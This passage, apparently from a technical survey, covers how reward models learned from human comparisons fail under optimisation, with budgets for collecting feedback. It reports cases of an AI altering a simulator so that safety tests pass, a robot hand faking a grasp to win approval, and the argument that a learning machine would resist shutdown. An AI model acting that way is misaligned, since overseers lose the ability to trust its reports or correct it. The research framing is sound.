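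The average weight across participants was 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list. The other four averages were between 0.04 and 0.12. Zilberstein and colleagues fixed these averages before optimising a policy. They calculated the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive, then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. The table shows how the network performed in a simulation of April to December 2019.

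| | Current policy | Most years of life gained | Optimised policy | Best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Disadvantaged communities, transplant rate | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Hard-to-match patients, transplant rate | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
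| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Most of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95 did not require 40 questions per person. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life uses no elicited weights and reaches 0.92, which accounts for about 92 percent of the improvement in utility. The detailed weights and better optimisation added the rest, mainly through more transplants for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients.

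The value of the answers therefore depends on what officials would have done without them. If they would have kept the current policy, the gain is 0.133. If they would have maximised years of life anyway, it is 0.011, and a few questions might have been enough to show that years of life mattered most. Both figures are based on the participants' own average weights, so they measure how well the program achieved the stated goal, not whether a different group would have chosen the same goal.

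Asking first and optimising afterwards was possible here partly because there were only six attributes. The upper limit on the expected number of questions grows slightly faster than the square of the number of attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility doesn't have to be a weighted sum, and can be any function in which more of each attribute is never worse, then finding the best result for two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

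People could also judge the attributes, such as deaths per year and miles travelled, and the simulator could calculate all six for any policy. The program therefore optimised the same quantities that people had compared, using weights that had predicted their answers reasonably well. Anything people cared about outside these six attributes had no influence on the policy.

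## What fails when the learned reward is then optimised

A reward model for a language model offers less assurance than the six figures in the heart transplant study. It has to infer what people like from pairs of replies, and optimisation then searches for replies that it scores even higher. This search can fail because it finds options that nobody had considered when the questions stopped, and because it favours options that the reward model overrates. The reward model's average error is also a poor guide to its error on the option finally chosen, and people may care about something that the model leaves out.

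### New options change the value of a question

After the tenant's first yes, asking whether w was above 0.75 had no value, because the adviser would recommend flat A either way. Suppose the adviser stops there, and then a perfectly quiet flat with the worst price comes onto the market. Its utility is w, so it beats A if w is above 0.667. The question about 0.75 is now worth about 0.006, because the adviser would recommend the new flat after a yes and A after a no. The expected loss from staying with A has risen from 0.0036 to 0.037.

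The figure of 0.0036 was correct for three flats and became wrong when there were four, even though the adviser had made no mistake about the tenant. Developers constantly face this problem because optimisation keeps producing new behaviour.

A guarantee is possible even when the menu is long. In the car rental study, the program searched all 62 billion possible cars for the strongest rival before it gave a guarantee. It could do so because it had a complete description of the possible cars and a utility formula that held for all of them. A developer with a neural reward model usually has neither.

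The number of available policies matters more when the reward is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems on this by Joar Skalse and colleagues, who call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. For a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always an imperfect reward function that is unhackable when paired with the true one. It might, for example, treat two policies as equally good when one is better. If the policies form a continuous range, the only reward functions that are unhackable in this sense are those that rank every policy as the true reward does and trivial ones that score all policies the same.

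If the tenant's weight on quiet is 0.9 and the adviser believes it is 0.7, the adviser still ranks flats A, B and C in the right order, so the error is harmless. But if a builder could offer any combination of scores, the adviser would prefer a flat with 0.4 for quiet and 0.8 for price to one with 0.5 for both, because it would estimate their utilities as 0.52 and 0.50. That choice would lower the tenant's true utility from 0.50 to 0.44.

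The theorem shows only that some such pair of policies exists, not that the optimiser will choose the worse one or that the mistake will be large. For example, if the builder could offer a flat with perfect scores for both, the adviser would choose it under either weight.

### The winner is partly chosen for its errors

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe how the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overrated, even when each estimate is right on average. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overrating shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. It averages 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, according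 to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figures.

A wider search makes the overrating worse. Suppose that true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

E[true value | estimate] = estimate × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

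The two variances are equal here, so on average half of any high estimate is error. The middle columns of the table show how this affects the option with the highest estimate. The last column shows the result when instead 999 estimates in 1,000 are exact and the other has an error with a standard deviation of 100.

| Options searched | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Winner's true value with rare, huge errors |
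|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

With ordinary errors, the estimate is too high by 1.09 for the top-rated of 10 options and by 2.29 for the top-rated of 1,000. The true value of the top-rated option still rises as the search widens, so a wider search remains worthwhile. The harm comes from believing the estimate. A developer who wants a true value of 4 would stop after 1,000 options, with an estimate of 4.58 but a true value of 2.29. If a familiar option is known to be worth 2.5, the developer would reject it for a new one that is worth 0.21 less on average.

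A Bayesian adviser avoids both mistakes by halving every uncertain estimate before making any comparison. The corrected estimates are right on average however many options the adviser searches, for the same reason that a Bayesian can check the odds after every answer. This works only if the adviser has the right distributions for the values and the errors. A fitted reward model is not a Bayesian estimate of this kind, because standard training does not reduce a high prediction according to how little evidence supports it.

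Developers can also measure the winning option again. A fresh, independent estimate is right on average, because the search did not select for its error. This corrects the developer's expectations but does not find a better option.

The last column is more worrying because the true value first rises and then collapses. In a search of 100 options, the winner is usually a good option with an accurate estimate. Among 10,000 options, about ten have huge errors in their estimates, and one of these almost always wins. An adviser who knew about such errors would distrust any estimated value of 100, but a program that maximises the estimate would choose that option.

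Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty on KL divergence does not always stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is more a risk for future reward models than a problem with current ones.

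### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurement of how the true reward changes during optimisation. Measuring it with people would have taken too many comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, trained smaller reward models on the rest, optimised language models against those, and scored the results with the gold model.

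They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing. Two formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

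Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly it bends downwards. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 replies. It would fall back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

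Normally distributed errors alone cannot explain why the true value falls, since they only slow its rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in every training example, a reward model might learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

They also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model:

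- More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
- Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

A one-step stopping rule can stop too early below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. A developer who bought 500 comparisons, then 500 more, and saw hardly any improvement would conclude that further comparisons were worthless. Similarly, the first answer from the tenant who is right 60 percent of the time has no value, although several answers together do. A real project might need more than 2,000 comparisons to reach the threshold, because people make mistakes, whereas the gold model always chose the reply it scored higher.

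β decreased smoothly as reward models got larger. The number of comparisons had a less regular effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for it.

Optimising a larger language model did not make overoptimisation worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Much like early stopping, a KL penalty made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but it did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

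The problem persists without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for them. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4 judging quality.

The gold model makes the experiment possible, but it measures only how far a learned reward departs from the judgements used to train it, not how far those judgements depart from what people want. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, for example, a robotic hand learned to win people's approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. A reward model can predict such mistaken approval perfectly. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model,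 which the GPT-3 models they used could not do.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

A developer can measure a reward model's error on comparisons it was not trained on, but this error is an average over the replies that people compared. Optimisation changes how often each reply occurs, so a small error is not enough reason to stop collecting comparisons.

Suppose a reward model gives its top score of 1 to two unusual replies, each of which the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts. One is truly worth 1, but the other is worth 0, as are all the ordinary replies, which the reward model scores correctly. The average squared error over the starting model's replies is only 0.0001. Yet a policy optimised against this reward model will choose one of the two unusual replies, and their scores don't distinguish the good one from the bad one. If it chooses the bad one, its true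 reward is 0 instead of 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit of this kind. They compare the chosen replies with those of a good target policy and measure how well the starting model covers that policy:

C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π*(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the target policy and the starting model give reply y, and the average is over the target policy's replies. If the target policy always gives one particular reply, C is 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives it, which is 10,000 in the example. Write ε² for the average squared error of the reward model over the starting model's replies. Then for any method of choosing replies, there is a case in which the expected loss is at least

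¼ · √(C · ε²)

The theorem requires C to be at least 16, and the method may use only the starting model and the reward model. In the example, C · ε² is 1, so the limit is a loss of 0.25, although the typical error (ε) is only 0.01. This is a worst case. Many reward models with the same average error would do less harm, but the developer cannot tell from the average error whether theirs is one of them.

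Collecting more comparisons does not always help. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the favourable case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula. With standard fitting, the error in the fitted reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, when measured on the kinds of pairs people compared. But they also construct a problem with four options in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

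In a simpler example, reply X has a true reward of 1, and replies Y and Z have a true reward of 0. People compare X with Y thousands of times but compare Y with Z only once, and Z has a one-half chance of winning that comparison. If Z wins, standard fitting gives it the highest reward the model allows, because Z has never lost a comparison. The policy then picks Z and gets a true reward 1 lower than it would with X. The expected loss therefore stays at about one half however many more times people compare X with Y, while the average error over the recorded comparisons approaches zero, because Z appears in only one of them.

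Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the comparisons. Z would then get a low score, because a single win is weak evidence, and the policy would pick X. In their problem with four options, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the best policy reasonably well. If Z really were the best reply, a pessimistic program would not pick it until people had compared it more often.

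Huang and colleagues apply pessimism when the language model generates a reply. In best-of-n sampling, a small n offers some protection because it makes rare replies unlikely to be sampled. If the starting model has a one-in-10,000 chance of writing a particular reply, that reply has a 1 percent chance of appearing in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 10,000. But too small an n also misses good replies. Huang and colleagues' method instead limits how much more likely any reply can become than it was under the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty setting is 0.01, a reply's probability can rise at most about a hundredfold, so a one-in-10,000 reply would appear at most about once in 100 times.

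With the right penalty, this method's loss matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased, but the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall. The right penalty depends on C and ε², which a developer usually doesn't know, so someone still has to tune it in practice.

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of comparisons they predict correctly, but accuracy is also a weak guide to the quality of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. This can happen when the model ranks all replies correctly but gives them nearly the same score, which leaves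 reinforcement learning with almost no signal. A less accurate model that spreads the scores further apart can then train a better policy in the same time.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same prediction error on new comparisons withstood optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. All their models had the same design and learned from the same source. A developer whose reward models also share a design and source can use prediction error to compare them, but not as a limit on how much the optimised policy could lose.

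### A perfect certificate for an unsafe flat

The problems so far arise because the program has learned the reward imperfectly. An adviser who knows the tenant's weights exactly can still give bad advice if the tenant cares about something the weights don't cover.

Suppose flat D scores 1 for both quiet and price. Its utility is w + (1 − w) = 1 for every weight w, so the adviser recommends it before asking anything. Every question about w has zero value, and the expected loss and maximum regret are also zero. FITradeoff would stop too, because D is the only candidate left.

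Flat D is also unsafe, and nobody asked about safety. If the danger lowers D's utility by 0.8, to 0.2, every tenant would be better off in flat B, which is worth 0.60. A tenant with a weight of 0.9 would be 0.63 worse off in D than in flat A. The adviser's calculations are free of error and noise, but they cover only quiet and price, so further answers about those two would only confirm the recommendation.

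An optimiser is more likely than a random choice to find such an option. A quiet flat at the lowest price is probably cheap because of some other fault, and a search based only on quiet and price will pick out such flats. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve both measures but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

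Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that have the wrong list of features. Their robot infers from a person's orders how much weight the person gives each feature, then does what seems best under those weights, even if that means disobeying. If people sometimes give poor orders and the robot's model is right, it does better than a robot that always obeys. But if its model is missing features, it disobeys too often and can do worse than an obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient, and in simulations it still did better than one that always obeyed.

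Suppose the tenant visits flat D and asks for flat B instead. No value of w makes B better than D, so an adviser who allows for the tenant's mistakes will treat the request as a slip and recommend D again. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot never follows an order unless the ordered action is best under some weights in its model, however often the person repeats it.

Such orders can also reveal that the robot's model lacks a feature. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would lead to the ordered action. If the model has the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

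The check works only if people have a chance to object. The tenant has to see flat D, or at least hear that it is the recommendation, because questions about imaginary flats that differ only in quiet and price would never bring up safety. The adviser can also allow for unknown objections from the start. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 10 percent chance that D has a serious fault that takes 0.8 off its utility. D is then worth 0.92 on average. Asking the tenant to inspect D, and switching to B if they find such a fault, raises the average to 0.96. The question is therefore worth 0.04, whereas before every question was worth zero. The adviser has to estimate the 10 percent from experience with other flats, since no answer about w could supply it.

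### When a machine has nothing left to learn

Researchers who study advanced AI similarly disagree about whether a machine uncertain about people's preferences will let them correct it or switch it off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the main objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI was responding to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, which hopes to build such machines.

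Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the hope that a machine uncertain about its utility function will let people switch it off, and the objection to that hope. In the hopeful case, a machine believes that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which. It begins to act on the first. When it sees its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the first function is wrong, but it cannot tell which of the other two is right. If a compromise between those two would score 0.5 under either one, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.7 under the right one, the machine does better by letting them switch it off.

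But the machine could also stay on, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that one. If this would score 0.9, it beats being switched off. Once the machine has learned what people know, their objections have no further value of information. A machine that expects to learn this later already has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

One reply is that this may not be a problem. If the right utility function is among the candidates and the machine's beliefs are sound, people would be worse off if they switched it off. On this view, the danger comes from a wrong list of candidates, as with flat D, and not from learning too much.

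Arbital agrees that if developers could write down a starting belief that was sure to lead to people's true values, they could let the machine learn and act on what it learned. It objects that nobody knows how to write one, and that people want an off switch precisely in case they get it wrong. If the true values are not among the candidates the machine considers, it will finish learning, become confident in the wrong function and explain away every protest. Both sides therefore agree that uncertainty protects people only while the machine still considers their true values possible, but they disagree about how likely developers are to achieve this.

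A more modest defence is that machines may remain far from that limit for a long time. While there is still substantial uncertainty, people's objections affect what the machines do, and developers can use the time to improve the list of candidates. Milli and colleagues' finding about extra features supports this, since a model that includes too many possibilities errs towards obedience, but it does not help with a feature that nobody thought to include.

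### How much the answers can convey

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a developer would have to provide to make a reward function safe for a very capable system. They start from the fact that k yes-or-no answers have at most 2ᵏ possible combinations, so a fixed training procedure can produce at most 2ᵏ different reward functions from them. The answers therefore carry at most k bits of information about what the person wants. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million reward functions, and 50,000 comparisons carry at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. Mistaken answers and overlapping questions reduce the amount of information further.

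Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits. It concerns a system that knows exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected learned reward. If the average true reward of the result is to reach a safety threshold V, the learned reward must contain at least this much information about the true one:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ v)

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any single outcome if it tried. The number v is the average reward plus half its standard deviation, which is roughly the true reward to expect if the system optimised a reward function unrelated to what people want. The KL term compares two weighted coins that come up heads with probabilities V and v.

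The formula makes sense if one imagines the developer writing a list of safe outcomes. If safe outcomes are rare, identifying one takes many bits. But the developer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one in a million is possible, the list needs about a million safe outcomes before it is likely to include one the system can bring about.

With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the developer needs at least 4 million bits, and so at least 4 million yes-or-no answers. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that for a coding system, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

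The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the system brings it about.
- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about any other.
- Which outcomes are possible is unrelated to how good they are.
- The developer fixes the learned reward before the system learns about its environment.

The independence assumption is the most doubtful. From a few answers about w, the adviser can work out how good every flat is, and about 40 answers were enough to estimate a person's six weights for heart transplants. If each flat's reward were independent of the others, the adviser would have to ask about every flat separately. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting outcomes fall into groups that share a reward. They argue that the number of bits may stay just as large, because a whole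 group may be as hard to bring about as a single outcome. But the groups' rewards are still independent, so the result does not cover a formula such as a weighted sum, which links the rewards of all outcomes.

The theorem is therefore most convincing where no simple formula captures what people want. With such a formula, a developer may need far fewer answers, but only if the formula includes everything that matters. Flat D shows what happens if it doesn't. Language models also learn a good deal about people's preferences from text before anyone collects a comparison. In this framework that information counts towards the total, so the comparisons need not supply all of it.

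Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for a system that is penalised for moving away from a set of simple starting policies, which are chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. If those policies sometimes differ in quality, then however few bits the developer can provide, some combination of learned reward and degree of optimisation gives a better result than the starting policies.

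Weak optimisation is safer because causing a disaster also takes skill. A robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, while a highly capable robot that pursues the wrong goal could rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wants. With moderate optimisation, even a crude reward can pick out the better of several ordinary policies without leading to the strange ones where the reward fails. In the table of rare, huge errors, the true value likewise falls from 2.39 after a search of 100 options to 0.04 after a search of 10,000. The theorem does not give the right amount of optimisation for a particular case, and it guarantees a gain only for a well-chosen reward.

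Limiting optimisation also limits how useful the system can be. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption that the developer fixes the reward in advance. If people can respond to what the system does, and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, nobody has to rank every possible outcome beforehand. They leave open whether this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

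## Setting a feedback budget and reopening the questions

Even if no affordable number of comparisons makes a learned reward safe to optimise without limit, a developer still has to decide how many to buy and how far to optimise the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the two decisions in one formula:

gain in true reward ≈ constant × √min(ln M, K)

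The gain depends on the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence budget limits how far optimisation may move the policy from its starting model.

### Two limits on the gain

The formula comes from a simple model in which the true reward of each possible reply is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each reply suits any given prompt with probability p. Without any information about the rewards, a policy gets the average reward. The aim is to find how far above this average a policy can get after people have compared M pairs of replies.

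The divergence budget sets one limit on the gain. A policy within K nats of the uninformed policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even with exact knowledge of every reward. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of up to 2σ, and raising that limit to 4σ takes 8 nats.

The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best compared reply that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM of the compared replies suit the prompt, and the best of them is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. If every reply suits every prompt (p = 1), 20,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.6σ.

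Aouad and colleagues also show how to get reasonably close to these limits by comparing every pair of replies. With 200 replies, this takes 19,900 comparisons. If people make no mistakes, their answers rank all 200, and the best reply is on average 2.7σ above the mean. As M and K grow, the gain from this design approaches at least 71 percent of the upper limit. Mistakes don't change the rate of growth, because each reply is in many comparisons and random errors tend to cancel out.

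Comparing every pair is wasteful, though. With error-free answers, a knockout tournament finds the best of 200 replies in 199 comparisons. The theory doesn't cover such a tournament, because it applies only to pairs that the developer chooses in advance, and the pairs in each later round depend on which replies won the round before.

### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. A language model generated 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection, and the large reward model labeled 300 pairs of replies per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Some were trained on exact labels and others on noisy labels, 33.6 percent of which were the reverse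 of the exact label.

They then optimised against each small reward model in two ways, by picking the best of up to 8,192 replies and by reweighting the replies to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each model and method, they recorded the highest true reward reached on 128 new prompts. The table shows how well four curves fit the reweighting results, measured by R², where 1 would be a perfect fit.

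| Reward model | Labels | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly does not grow in proportion to M or √M. The evidence that it follows √ln M rather than ln M is much weaker. With exact labels, √ln M predicts significantly better for the two larger reward models, but the difference is not significant for the smallest. With noisy labels, ln M fits slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √ln M departs from a straight line in ln M by at most about 4 percent of its total rise.

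Aouad and colleagues found the best amount of optimisation by looking at the true reward, which a real developer can only estimate by asking people. They also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the curve doesn't show the effect of collecting more comparisons per prompt.

### Working out the budget

For the three flats, questions eventually became worthless because no answer could change the recommendation. With this formula, comparisons never become worthless. If K grows along with ln M, the gain rises without limit, though ever more slowly, so the only reason to stop collecting comparisons is their cost.

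Suppose the gain is worth $100,000 × √(ln M) to the developer and a comparison costs $1. One more comparison then adds 100,000 / (2M√(ln M)) dollars. This equals its price when

M√(ln M) = 50,000

which happens at about 16,000 comparisons. The table gives the answer for other prices.

| Price per comparison | Comparisons to buy | Total cost | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,800 | $18,000 | $274,000 |
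| $1 | 16,000 | $16,000 | $311,000 |
| $0.10 | 145,000 | $14,500 | $345,000 |
| $0.01 | 1,330,000 | $13,300 | $376,000 |

When the price falls tenfold, the developer should buy about nine times as many comparisons, so total spending hardly changes. The top row is doubtful because it falls below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found. Above such a threshold the curve flattens steadily, and a developer can safely judge each batch by what it alone would add. Going from 14,000 to 16,000 comparisons adds about $2,150 of value for $2,000, while going from 16,000 to 18,000 adds about $1,890 for the same price.

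Uncertainty about the curve's exact shape makes little difference. If the gain followed ln M instead, with the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the developer should buy 16,400 comparisons at $1 each, or 164,000 at $0.10.

The $100,000 multiplier has to be measured. A developer who has bought 12,000 comparisons can train one policy on all of them and another on a random 3,000. √(ln M) is 0.235 higher at 12,000 comparisons than at 3,000, so if the first policy is worth $23,500 more, the multiplier is $100,000. Someone still has to put a dollar value on better replies, for example based on how many customers stay.

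A rough estimate is enough. Buying 8,000 comparisons instead of 16,000 would lower the net benefit by about $3,300, and buying 32,000 would lower it by about $5,100. Both losses are less than 2 percent of the total.

The divergence budget K should grow with the data, roughly as ln(pM). If K stays at 2 nats, the gain can't exceed 2σ however many comparisons the developer collects. If K grows and M does not, the policy shifts towards replies that the comparisons provide no information about. In the theory, the extra optimisation is merely wasted, because the proof uses a Bayesian estimate of each reward, but with an ordinary fitted reward model it can lead to overoptimisation.

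The formula is more useful for adjusting K than for setting its first value, because nobody knows p. With 16,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 7.4 nats if p is 0.1 and 5.1 nats if p is 0.01. In best-of-n sampling, these values correspond to choosing from about 4,300 replies and about 430 replies. A developer therefore has to find a good starting value by trying several and asking people to judge the results. After that, ten times as many comparisons support another 2.3 nats, or ten times as many replies to choose from.

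The experiment's limits also apply to the budget. The large reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so raters shared no errors and overlooked no attributes. The same calculation would not detect a danger like the one in flat D. Real people may also respond differently from a reward model with random errors, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

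### Buying comparisons all at once or in rounds

Researchers can collect some comparisons, optimise the policy, and then ask people to compare examples of the new policy's behaviour, instead of choosing all the pairs in advance. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

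Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why collecting comparisons in rounds helps. The starting model rarely writes the kind of reply the best policy would write, so most comparisons in the first batch reveal little about such replies. After one round of optimisation, the policy writes them more often, so the next batch is more informative.

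C measures how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, R is how far apart the two may be, and ε is the error the developer will accept. In their model, ignoring constants and minor factors, one-off collection needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Collection in rounds needs about C · ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, one-off collection needs about a million comparisons and collection in rounds needs about 39,000. The omitted constants can be large, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two methods.

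The guarantee requires each batch to be larger than a minimum size that depends on C, so a developer who splits the budget into many tiny batches loses the guarantee. Under an extra assumption about coverage, Kim and colleagues show that the batches can shrink after the first, provided the last one is large. The first batch has to move the policy into the right region, where the last one refines it.

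They also tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter language model, using labels from another reward model. The method adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons. An AI judge then compared the tuned model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| One-off comparisons, three passes | 41.3% |
| One round | 39.8% |
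| Two rounds | 43.2% |
| Three rounds | 45.4% |

Each round brought new labels, while the one-off method went through its first set three times, so some of the rounds method's extra 4 points may come from having more data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi come closer to separating the two effects in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, using a larger reward model in place of people, and collected preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. Pooling the data from all rounds gave the best results. But even a reward model trained only on the latest batch held up much better under optimisation in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh replies help even when the amount of data stays the same. The gap between predicted and true reward narrowed with each round, with most of the improvement in the first three.

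The model that each round starts from also matters. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original model each round and optimising it against the newest reward model. When they continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimised in an early round did not recover, even with a better reward model.

Kim and colleagues identify a related problem with methods that penalise each round only for moving away from the previous round's policy. If the reward model stays the same, five such rounds with a penalty strength of 0.05 end at the same policy as one round with a strength of 0.01. In their experiment, the win rate of one such method peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth. A developer should therefore measure the divergence budget from the original model.

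A poor choice of pairs can also waste rounds of feedback. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which one reply is good and two are equally bad. An existing method favours the bad replies because its estimates of how they compare with the good one are uncertain. But it draws both replies in each comparison from the same policy, so people keep comparing one bad reply with the other. There is at least a 16 percent chance that this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. To avoid this, Li and Yan compare the current policy's reply with the previous policy's. Always comparing new replies with the starting model's wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a poor starting model loses nearly every time and the comparisons provide little information.

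The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind and updated both it and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. The language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the program requested a comparison of the two replies for which the predictions of 100 small variants of the reward model differed most. When the task was to label a comment as positive or negative, for instance, the predictions differed little for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but more for "positive" and "Neutral."

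With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method performed as well as one-off collection did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with this method would match a billion collected one-off, but that projection extends the one-off curve to 5,000 times the most data they tested. They report that earlier methods with continuous updates improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

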